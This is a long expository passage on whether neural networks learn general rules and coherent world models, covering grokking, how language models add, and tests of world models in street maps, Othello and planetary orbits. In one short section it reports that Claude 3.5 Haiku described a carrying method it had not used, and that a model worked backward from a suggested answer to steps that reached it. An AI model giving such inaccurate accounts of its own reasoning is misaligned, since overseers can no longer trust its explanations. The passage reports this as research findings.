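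KataGo can't entirely lack a concept of when a group is safe, because playing Go well requires judging this correctly in nearly every game. But it evidently hasn't learned the general rule, which applies to a ring as it does to any other group. It may use a set of heuristics for common shapes, or a single procedure that fails when a group forms a ring. In both cases the concept is flawed rather than missing, and self-play rarely exposes the flaw because neither side tries to build such rings. The test for misrepresentation, with a probe for safety, could help show whether KataGo misjudges the ring or judges it correctly but fails to act on that judgment.

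Strong human players also have blind spots, and one such lapse would not persuade anyone that a grandmaster has no concept of checkmate. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed in 2008 that chess experts who had noticed a familiar way to force checkmate often missed a shorter one. The players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to squares that mattered for the first solution. In the study by Schut and colleagues, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, much as Leela finds a sacrifice but plays something safer.

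KataGo generalised less from the correction than a human player would. It trained on many examples and still lost to an oblong ring. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the shapes inside the newer rings are easy for a person to handle. A player who understands why one ring died can apply the reason to a ring of any size.

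## Does a network that learns arithmetic learn the rule?

Researchers can check a network's method for addition step by step because addition has a known rule that covers every case. For king safety, which has no exact definition, they can only compare a chess network with approximations such as Stockfish's formula. The clearest results come from small transformers trained on only one kind of addition.

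### Addition on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Nine hours after 7 o'clock it is 4 o'clock, because 9 + 7 = 16 and the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add this way with 113 numbers instead of 12, so that 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that 55 comes after 54.

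The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the other pairs, which means it had memorised the examples. Nanda and colleagues kept training it on the same examples, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed improvement in 2022 and called it grokking.

Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network's internal workings to find out what had replaced the memorised answers. The network had arranged the numbers around circles and was adding them as rotations. Adding 9 and 7 on a clock works the same way. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. These add up to 480 degrees, and subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 120, which is the position of 4.

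The network doesn't store angles as such. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and it can't add angles by adding coordinates. It has to multiply them, following two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 7, the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 120 degrees.

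With 113 numbers, the network places a at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes round the circle. It then gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. On the clock, 4 scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side, scores −1.

On a single circle of 113 numbers, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise could put it ahead. The network solves this by adding the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others. If all five circles counted equally, the best wrong answer would get only 52% of the right answer's total.

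Several kinds of evidence support this account. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that the vectors for the numbers consisted almost entirely of six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later layers used five of these. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output increased the loss substantially, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The network therefore depended on the circles, and the rest of its output was mostly noise.

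The circles also meet the minimal definition of a world model. On each circle, adding 1 rotates every number by the same angle, just as it moves every number one place along in modular arithmetic, and the network depends on this correspondence to get the right answers.

### What happens before test accuracy rises

The network changed gradually before its accuracy suddenly rose. Nanda and colleagues took copies of the network saved during training and measured how well each did with only the five frequencies and without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it built up the rotation method, while its loss on the test pairs hardly changed. Its test results improved only after that, as it lost the memorised answers.

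They attribute both steps to weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the one in AlphaZero's loss. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising the answers does, so the penalty favours it. Without this or a similar constraint, the networks never grokked. With enough training data, performance on training and test pairs improved together, without the delay.

So the network contained much of a general method for thousands of passes while still failing the test. Anyone who judged it only by its answers would have underestimated what it had learned.

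Training doesn't always produce the same circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studied two-layer networks without attention and traced the frequencies they learned to their random initial weights. The frequencies 14 and 35 therefore have no special role in arithmetic.

### Another procedure on the same circles

Networks can differ in their method as well as their frequencies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. In the standard kind, attention varies with the input, which lets the network multiply values that come from the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention in the other kind, so it could not multiply them this way. Both kinds arranged the numbers on circles. The standard network used the rotation method, which the paper calls the Clock, and the network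 with fixed attention used another method, called the Pizza.

The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock, the midpoints between 9 and 7 and between 10 and 6 both lie in the direction of 240 degrees, while the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, at 60 degrees. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints are on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

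This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint between 11 and 5 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 1 and 7, although the right answers are 4 and 8. The scores for a candidate answer c show the difference between the methods:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre, which is 0.87 for 9 and 7 and zero for 11 and 5. If a network uses the Pizza method, its score for the right answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are.

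Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in the network with fixed attention. When they kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. They also trained networks intermediate between the two kinds and found sharp switches from one method to the other. Some networks used arrangements that weren't circles.

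A probe that looked for circles would have given the same result for both methods, so finding the right representation doesn't show what a network does with it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that a single abstract algorithm underlies the solutions. This need not contradict Zhong and colleagues, because in outline both methods place numbers on circles, combine them and read off a direction. Predicting which sums a network will get wrong still requires the details of its method.

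### How language models add

In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to do ordinary (non-modular) addition accurately on six-digit numbers and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction, so those parts evidently did something more general than store sums.

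That network was trained only on addition, whereas a language model is trained on text with sums scattered through it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. Within a certain range, these models read a number of up to three digits as a single token, so they don't receive its digits separately.

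The researchers found that about 1.5% of the neurons in the later layers of the smaller Llama model were enough for most of its arithmetic. They compared the inputs that activated each important neuron with a list of simple patterns, and 91% matched at least one. One neuron, for instance, responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. It takes several such neurons to solve 226 − 68. If other neurons raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would fit both patterns, and a third pattern could pick out 158.

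Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics. To test this, they switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. The model kept some of its accuracy because several patterns apply to every problem. When it got a problem wrong, it still had heuristics for that problem, but their combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker than usual.

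They also examined copies of Pythia saved during training. The heuristics built up gradually, with no sign of an earlier method or of a later switch like the one in grokking. The researchers drew up the list of patterns themselves, so a neuron that fits "results between 150 and 180" may be part of something more orderly that wasn't on the list.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found such an order in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represented each number on a helix, a curve that goes round in circles while it moves forward, like the thread of a screw. In their formula, the activations for a number a are a fitted combination of

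a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term places the number along a line, and each value of T adds a circle. On the circle for T = 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position. On the circle for T = 2, even numbers are at one point and odd numbers at the other.

In this account, the model adds numbers by adding their angles, as on the clock. For 36 + 59, the angles on the ten-circle are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 95. On the hundred-circle, 129.6 and 212.4 degrees add up to 342, the position of 95. The line distinguishes 95 from 195, which has the same position on every circle.

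To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced its activations with those the helix formula gives for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the original sum's answer by up to 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the original number's real activations and 3.1 for a formula of the same length without waves. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect.

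Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J's layers. A few attention heads copy the two helices to the last token, the following layers produce a helix for the sum, and the final layers turn it into an answer. But the researchers couldn't isolate the multiplication that rotation requires. Their account also fits the most accurate model least well. Llama 3.1-8B got 98% of the sums right, compared with about 80% for the other two models, but the helix for the sum mattered less in it. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods the models combine.

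In the third account, from 2025, Anthropic used circuit tracing to follow how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One combined "near 36" with "near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The features for adding 6 and 9 were active in written sums and also when the model predicted the year of a journal article from the volume number, 36, and the year before the journal began, 1959. When the researchers replaced them with features for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore used the same addition features in very different kinds of text.

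### Where the three accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues deny that language models use a single algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say they have found one for addition. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Much of it may be about how to describe the same neurons.

| Account | Size of the answer | Last digit and similar properties |
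|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Neurons for ranges of results | Neurons for patterns such as "the first number is even" |
| Helix | The line and the hundred-circle | The circles for 2, 5 and 10 |
| Parallel paths | A sum near 92 | A 6 and a 9 give a 5 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons rise and fall in waves as the numbers increase, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 or 100. A neuron that is active only near the top of its wave will look like a heuristic for a range of results if the period is 100, or for even or odd numbers if the period is 2. The heuristics may therefore be how the helix appears when neurons are examined individually.

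The accounts still differ on how the model gets from the two numbers to their sum. In the rotation account, the model handles every pair the same way, whereas Anthropic's tracing found effectively a table, with separate features for separate pairs of last digits. A table could also explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate, because an entry for 6 and 9 would put the sum at the right point on the ten-circle without any multiplication. Researchers would have to test all three accounts on one model to decide between them. The models studied date from 2021 to 2024, and larger or newer ones may add differently.

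A network can use a memorised table and still follow a rule. The school method of addition also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, and "6 and 9 give a 5" holds for every pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9. The two methods differ in how they find the tens. The school method gets them exactly, by carrying, while Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the size of the sum. An estimate that is always within four of the true sum gives the right answer every time, but one that is off by more than five gives the wrong tens.

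### The method a model describes

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced how it had reached 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so it had not used the method it described.

MYCIN explained its reasoning by showing physicians the rule it was running. A language model learns to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it learns to add from training that makes its answers more accurate. Its explanation therefore shows that it can describe the school method, but is poor evidence of how it adds.

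When a model writes out its steps before it answers, the steps become part of its input and can affect the result. Anthropic traced a model's calculation of the square root of 0.64 and found that the written steps matched the internal calculation. In another example, a person suggested an answer to a calculation that was too hard for the model to do directly. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of this work, the model started from the suggested answer and found steps that led to it.

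### A general mechanism on top of shortcuts

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) followed a transformer as it learned another task with an exact rule. It had to read short programs like this one and give the value of the variable in the last line:

```
k = 2
j = k
w = j
b = j
#w:
```

The answer is 2, because w equals j, j equals k and k equals 2. The real programs had 17 lines, with chains of up to four steps and other chains that didn't affect the answer. Linking a name to a value is a basic operation in symbol systems, but nothing in a transformer's design does it directly.

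The network learned in three phases:

| Phase | Accuracy | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| Up to step 800 | About 12% | Answered with some digit |
| Steps 1,200 to 14,000 | Rose to 56% | Favoured a number from the first or second line |
| Steps 34,000 to 105,400 | Rose to over 99% | Followed the chain |

The network's shortcut in the middle phase worked as often as it did because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. The network was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was in the first line.

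To see how the fully trained network worked, Wu and colleagues replaced some of its activations with ones from runs in which the chain started with a different number. When a chain started below the first line, specific attention heads moved the number along it one step at a time. If the example had other lines above it, they would move the number from the 2 to the k in the next line, then to the j in the line after that, and finally to the query.

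But if a chain had at least two steps and its number was in the first line, as in the example, the network still used the old shortcut and sent the number straight to the end. It overrode the shortcut only when necessary. In the grokking experiment, by contrast, the memorised answers disappeared. A network can therefore have a general mechanism and still answer many questions without it, which could not be inferred from this network's accuracy of over 99.9%.

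The evidence for the mechanism is incomplete because the researchers could trace the number only partway through four-step chains. No program had a longer chain, so the results don't show that the network could follow a ten-step chain.

### What "learning the rule" can mean

If learning a rule means giving the same outputs as the rule, then whether a network has learned it depends on which inputs are tested. The modular-addition network matched the rule on its training pairs while it still relied on memorised answers. The evidence that a network has learned the rule gets stronger as it correctly answers more unfamiliar cases, but no test can cover every case in ordinary addition.

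A stricter demand is that the network follow a procedure that works in every case for a reason that follows from the rule. This is more reasonable than requiring the procedure taught in school, since that would imply that people who use an abacus, or who round numbers and correct the result, don't know how to add. Rotation meets the demand because angles on a circle obey the same laws as modular sums. The Pizza method with a single circle doesn't, and neither does a shortcut that looks for a number in the first line of a program.

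Learning the rule could also mean having the same concepts that people have. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking on modular addition as a change from "rote memorization to principled understanding". This fairly describes the network's general method, and the circles on which it represents numbers capture how modular numbers are related. But the network has only 113 tokens and one operation. It can't count objects or add with a different modulus, so it has much less of the concept of a number than a child who can do sums.

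A pupil can carry digits correctly without knowing what they stand for, and so have the procedure without the concept. GPT-J is closer to having the concept without a reliable procedure. Its activations place numbers in order and group them by last digit, and it uses this arrangement to add, but it gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong.

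## Can a network predict almost perfectly without a coherent model of what it predicts?

GPT-J's wrong sums show that its method of adding is unreliable. A network that makes almost no errors is harder to judge. It could still mistake one situation for two different ones, or treat two different situations as the same, where this rarely affects its predictions. Researchers have reported such flaws in networks trained on street directions, board games and planetary orbits, but they disagree about what the flaws mean.

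### Legal turns on an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether transformers could learn a street map from directions alone. They used records of taxi rides to build routes through Manhattan, which they mapped as 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the starting junction, the destination and then every move, such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from the shortest routes and another from routes that wandered at random. A third learned from the shortest routes after the researchers varied the streets' lengths to imitate traffic.

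The networks' results suggested that they had learned the map. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, they produced a valid route 96% to 99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Their most probable next move was almost always legal. A linear probe could also identify the current junction from their activations with at least 91% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

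Predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that a network has a coherent model of a game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no record of the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

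A better test checks sequences of several moves. In the corridor, cells 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, but L, L is legal only from cell 3. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states, shows more generally that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from only one of them. Histories that lead to the same state allow the same continuations.

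Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this principle. They counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave each of its moves a probability above 1%. The compression test compares two routes that reach the same junction and have the same destination, and the network passes if it allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test compares two routes that lead to different states, using the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these that the network also allows after only that route. Precision is the share of the shortest continuations allowed by the network after only one route that are in fact legal after only that route.

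| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe for junction | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varied lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low recall of the networks trained on shortest routes may partly reflect their task. They learned to avoid legal turns that lead away from the destination, so they would disallow many legal continuations even with a perfect map. Their poor compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the shortest way from a junction to a destination doesn't depend on how the driver reached the junction. The network trained on random routes could tell junctions apart almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests. This test is so strict that a network can fail it because a single move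 has a probability just above 1% after one route and just below 1% after the other.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the maps that the networks' routes implied. Their program started with the real junctions and added a false street only when it couldn't otherwise follow a route. Even the map from the network trained on random routes contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. To check whether independent errors could explain this, they corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. This makes independent errors an unlikely explanation, but a network with a good map might also produce such routes if it occasionally lost track of its position and then gave several wrong directions in a row.

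They then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's move with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows how often the finished route was valid.

| Chance of a detour at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
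| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes evidently had no map it could use to find a new route. The network trained on random routes handled detours well except when they were most frequent, so its compression failures did little harm here. Its training had also included roundabout routes, so detours were less unusual for it.

Li and colleagues had trained two Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well on the same tests of compression and distinction, and it kept playing almost perfectly after detours. The one trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as a detour occurred. In both the taxi and Othello experiments, networks trained on random data were more coherent than those trained on purposeful behaviour, perhaps because random data cover more of the unusual situations.

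Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were allowed, and so its compression score was only 0.21. Newer models may do better.

### Same state, same prediction

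A network can also have a coherent model for one task and not use it for another. Vafa and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned networks on new tasks. A few examples never determine a general rule, so every learner has to favour some rules over others. This tendency is called its inductive bias.

To measure this tendency in the corridor, they fine-tuned 100 copies of the network to predict arbitrary labels for the cells. Each copy learned from 100 move sequences and its own random labels, 0 or 1. They then compared the copies' predictions for pairs of new sequences, x and x′:

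R-IB = P(same prediction for x and x′ | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction for x and x′ | different states)

R-IB is the inductive bias towards respecting the state, and D-IB is the inductive bias towards distinguishing states. Suppose that four fine-tuned copies give these labels:

| Moves so far | Cell | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, R | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
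| R, stay, R | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R, R, R, R | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first two histories end in the same cell. Three of the four copies give them the same label, so R-IB is 3/4 = 0.75. The other five pairs of histories end in different cells, which makes 20 comparisons across the four copies. The labels differ in six of these comparisons, so D-IB is 6/20 = 0.30.

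Since the labels are random, a perfect network would still give two different cells the same label half the time, and its D-IB would be 0.5. A network that guessed every label would have an R-IB of 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Doubling both scores and subtracting 1 from R-IB does this, and turns the example's scores into 0.50 and 0.60. On this scale, some simple strategies would score as follows if every pair of cells were equally common:

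| How the fine-tuned network assigns labels | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| One label for each cell | 1 | 1 |
| The same label for every history | 1 | 0 |
| A coin toss for each history | 0 | 1 |
| One label for each set of legal moves | 1 | 0.7 |

The value of 0.7 comes from the ten possible pairs of different cells. Cells 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves, so the three pairs among them always get the same label. The other seven pairs get different labels half the time, which gives a raw score of 3.5/10 = 0.35.

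Vafa and colleagues compared networks trained to predict moves with untrained ones, which had random weights before the fine-tuning. These are the scores for three of the five kinds of network they tested, without and with that training:

| Network | Corridor R-IB | Corridor D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
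| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Training on moves in the corridor made every kind of network more consistent about histories that end in the same cell. The transformer gave them the same label about 74% of the time, compared with 63% without it. It improved less than the LSTM and Mamba-2, which keep a running memory as they read a sequence and so have a natural place to store the current cell. All the networks did better in shorter corridors.

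In Othello, the transformer did no better than an untrained one at giving the same treatment to move sequences that lead to the same board, and it did worse at distinguishing different boards. The test covers only a small part of the game, because its sequences all came from 210 openings that play the same ten moves in different orders. Vafa and colleagues chose these openings so that a network couldn't score well just by checking whether two sequences contain the same moves.

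### Grouping states by their legal moves

A network can predict legal moves without separating states that allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues measured how much their networks grouped such states together by calculating D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. In the corridor, the transformer scored 0.63 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.71 for the others. In Othello, the scores were 0.46 and 0.63. Every kind of network scored lower for pairs with the same legal moves, and they report that the difference was statistically significant.

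A network that labelled states purely by their legal moves would score 0 on pairs with the same moves and 1 on all other pairs. The transformer's scores are far from these, so it only tends to group states by legal moves. The corridor result could also come from the distance between cells. Cells with the same legal moves are 1.3 places apart on average, compared with 2.3 for cells with different legal moves, so a network that tracked position but treated nearby cells as similar would show the same kind of difference.

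They also fine-tuned a network to output the whole Othello board. The boards it produced often contained mistakes but still had the right set of legal moves. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that training contributes less to a network's record of squares that don't affect the next move. But random mistakes would also sometimes leave the legal moves unchanged, so these boards should be compared with a baseline of boards with random errors.

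### What failed transfer shows about Othello

The poor Othello scores are compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT's record of the board, because a network can use the board to predict moves and still not reliably base new rules on it when it has only a few examples. A poor score is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a representation of the board.

The arbitrary labels may also make the test a poor measure of how well a network records the board. Othello networks represent each square along its own directions, so two boards that differ by one disc produce similar activations. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, a network would tend to give such boards the same label, so its D-IB would be low even if it had recorded every disc correctly. R-IB doesn't have this problem, because if two sequences lead to the same board and the network labels them differently, something besides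 the board must have influenced its predictions.

Training on moves helped a great deal when the new tasks had less arbitrary rules. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to judge which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% if it had not. Training on moves also improved its results on two tasks about where Black's discs were. It had evidently learned something useful about the board from predicting moves.

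They argue that networks with better inductive bias scores also do better on these tasks. They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between task performance and an overall score, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), but give only the size of each correlation, not its direction. When calculated from the published scores, the correlations with accuracy are negative, meaning that networks with higher overall scores tended to do worse. An untrained network had by far the highest overall score, because its inconsistent labels gave it a D-IB of 0.99, and it was worst or nearly worst on all three tasks. These results therefore don't confirm that the scores predict how well a network will transfer.

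In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that the study is about whether such systems have so far moved from good predictions to world models, not whether they can.

### Planets without gravity

For an example from science, the same study turned to planetary motion. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His laws predict a planet's position accurately but don't explain it. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies,

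F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the bodies' masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also applies to cannonballs and tides.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. A forecast that no planet would move had an average squared error about 6,000 times larger than the transformer's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times larger 100 steps ahead.

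They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. It predicted the rest poorly. For comparison, they gave a simple program the true positions, velocities and masses. The program predicted each force from the two most similar cases it had seen, and did well.

To find out what law the network's predictions followed, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions:

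| Sample | Best formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

For the comparison program, the same search found Newton's law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But such a search returns the best formula it finds even if none fits well, and three of the five formulas leave out distance. It seems more likely that the network's predictions followed no simple law than that they followed five different ones.

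The comparison was also uneven because the comparison program received the planet's mass directly, while the network had to infer the effect of the mass from two known forces in each test system. The mass can't be recovered from the planet's positions, since a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier sun.

The test on our own solar system avoids this problem, because Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces for each planet to a maximum of 1. The network then needed only the planet's direction and distance from the sun, and it still did badly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so both move noticeably. This time, the search returned m₁ / exp(r), which at least makes the force weaker at greater distances but isn't Newton's law.

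### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that transformers can learn the force, but that the set-up of this experiment prevented it. They first examined the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. The tokens' vectors started out random, so nothing in the input showed that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501. Othello and modular addition networks also have to discover the order of their tokens, but they have only 60 and 113 tokens, respectively.

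Liu and colleagues searched the published network for a direction along which the tokens' vectors varied with the tokens' coordinates. The best direction had an R² of about 0.86. The vectors preserved the rough layout of space but not the detail, so points on a circle formed four fuzzy clusters.

To see what would improve the map, they trained small networks on simple waves. If D is the number of training tokens and V the number of different tokens, the error in the map was about

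1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of intervals therefore required about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. Using fewer intervals helped most, but using too few made the predictions coarse.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" because the force depends on distance. That overstates the problem, since the network could not have predicted positions so accurately without recovering them in some form. The 0.86 figure describes only linear directions in the vectors at the network's input. Later layers may contain a better map, and Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store one non-linearly.

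They then used coordinates instead of tokens. This makes the map exact, but the network's small errors become part of its next input and grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely solved this problem. Networks trained this way predicted orbits better than networks with tokens, regardless of the amount of data.

What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they could use. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes for the force and for the shape and orientation of the ellipse. They report these approximate values of R²:

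| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

They conclude that the network with 100 positions fits an ellipse and continues along it, as Kepler did, while the network with two positions computes forces, as Newton did. The network with 100 positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

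One can see why two positions lead to forces by working out the next position. If a planet was at r₁ and is now at r₂, then after another short interval Δt it will be at about

r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ − GM(Δt)² r₂ / ‖r₂‖³

where M is the sun's mass. The part 2r₂ − r₁ continues the motion in a straight line, and the rest is the effect of the sun's pull. For example, let GM be 1 and Δt be 0.2, and suppose that the planet has moved from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.02, 0.20). The pull moves it 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.98, 0.20), which is the next point on a circle. A network with only two positions has to compute something like this pull to predict well, so it is no surprise that a probe can find it.

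The calculation works because every orbit in Liu and colleagues' data has the same GM. In the original experiment, the suns' masses varied by up to a factor of ten. Two positions aren't enough to determine the mass, so a network would need at least three to work out the pull. The two-position network therefore shows that a transformer can represent the force under favourable conditions, but restricting a network to two positions would not work on the original data.

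The evidence also comes only from probes. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) found that networks which predict the next state of simple physical systems may not use information that a probe can read. In a network trained on a pendulum, a probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00. Liao and Cao then replaced the value along the probe's direction with the value from another state and measured whether the prediction changed accordingly. The correlation was −0.01. For a planet's orbit, the probe's R² was 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02.

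This matters for the ellipse because, among orbits around the same sun, the energy determines the length of the ellipse's long axis. But the pendulum network received the full current state, so it did not need the energy. A network that receives only noisy positions might well need the ellipse. Liao and Cao also changed only one direction at a time, which they acknowledge can miss information stored in several places. A more direct test would be to change the ellipse in Liu and colleagues' network and check whether its predictions follow the new one.

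In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the original. They kept the long context and the 7,000 intervals and fine-tuned networks on 25 known forces per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted forces by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 if they match. An ordinary network averaged 0.34. The best network averaged 0.54, which corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees. It used positions relative to the sun and was also trained to predict how its own activations for a planet would change when the planet moved by a given amount.

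This additional goal involved no forces or masses, so training without physics labels can make a network better at learning about forces. The advantage remained when the orbits were more elongated or the sun was twice as heavy. But the result comes from a single training run, and an error of 57 degrees is still far from Newton's law. The networks also trained on only 100,000 orbits, so their failures are weak evidence about what a network could learn from the much larger original dataset.

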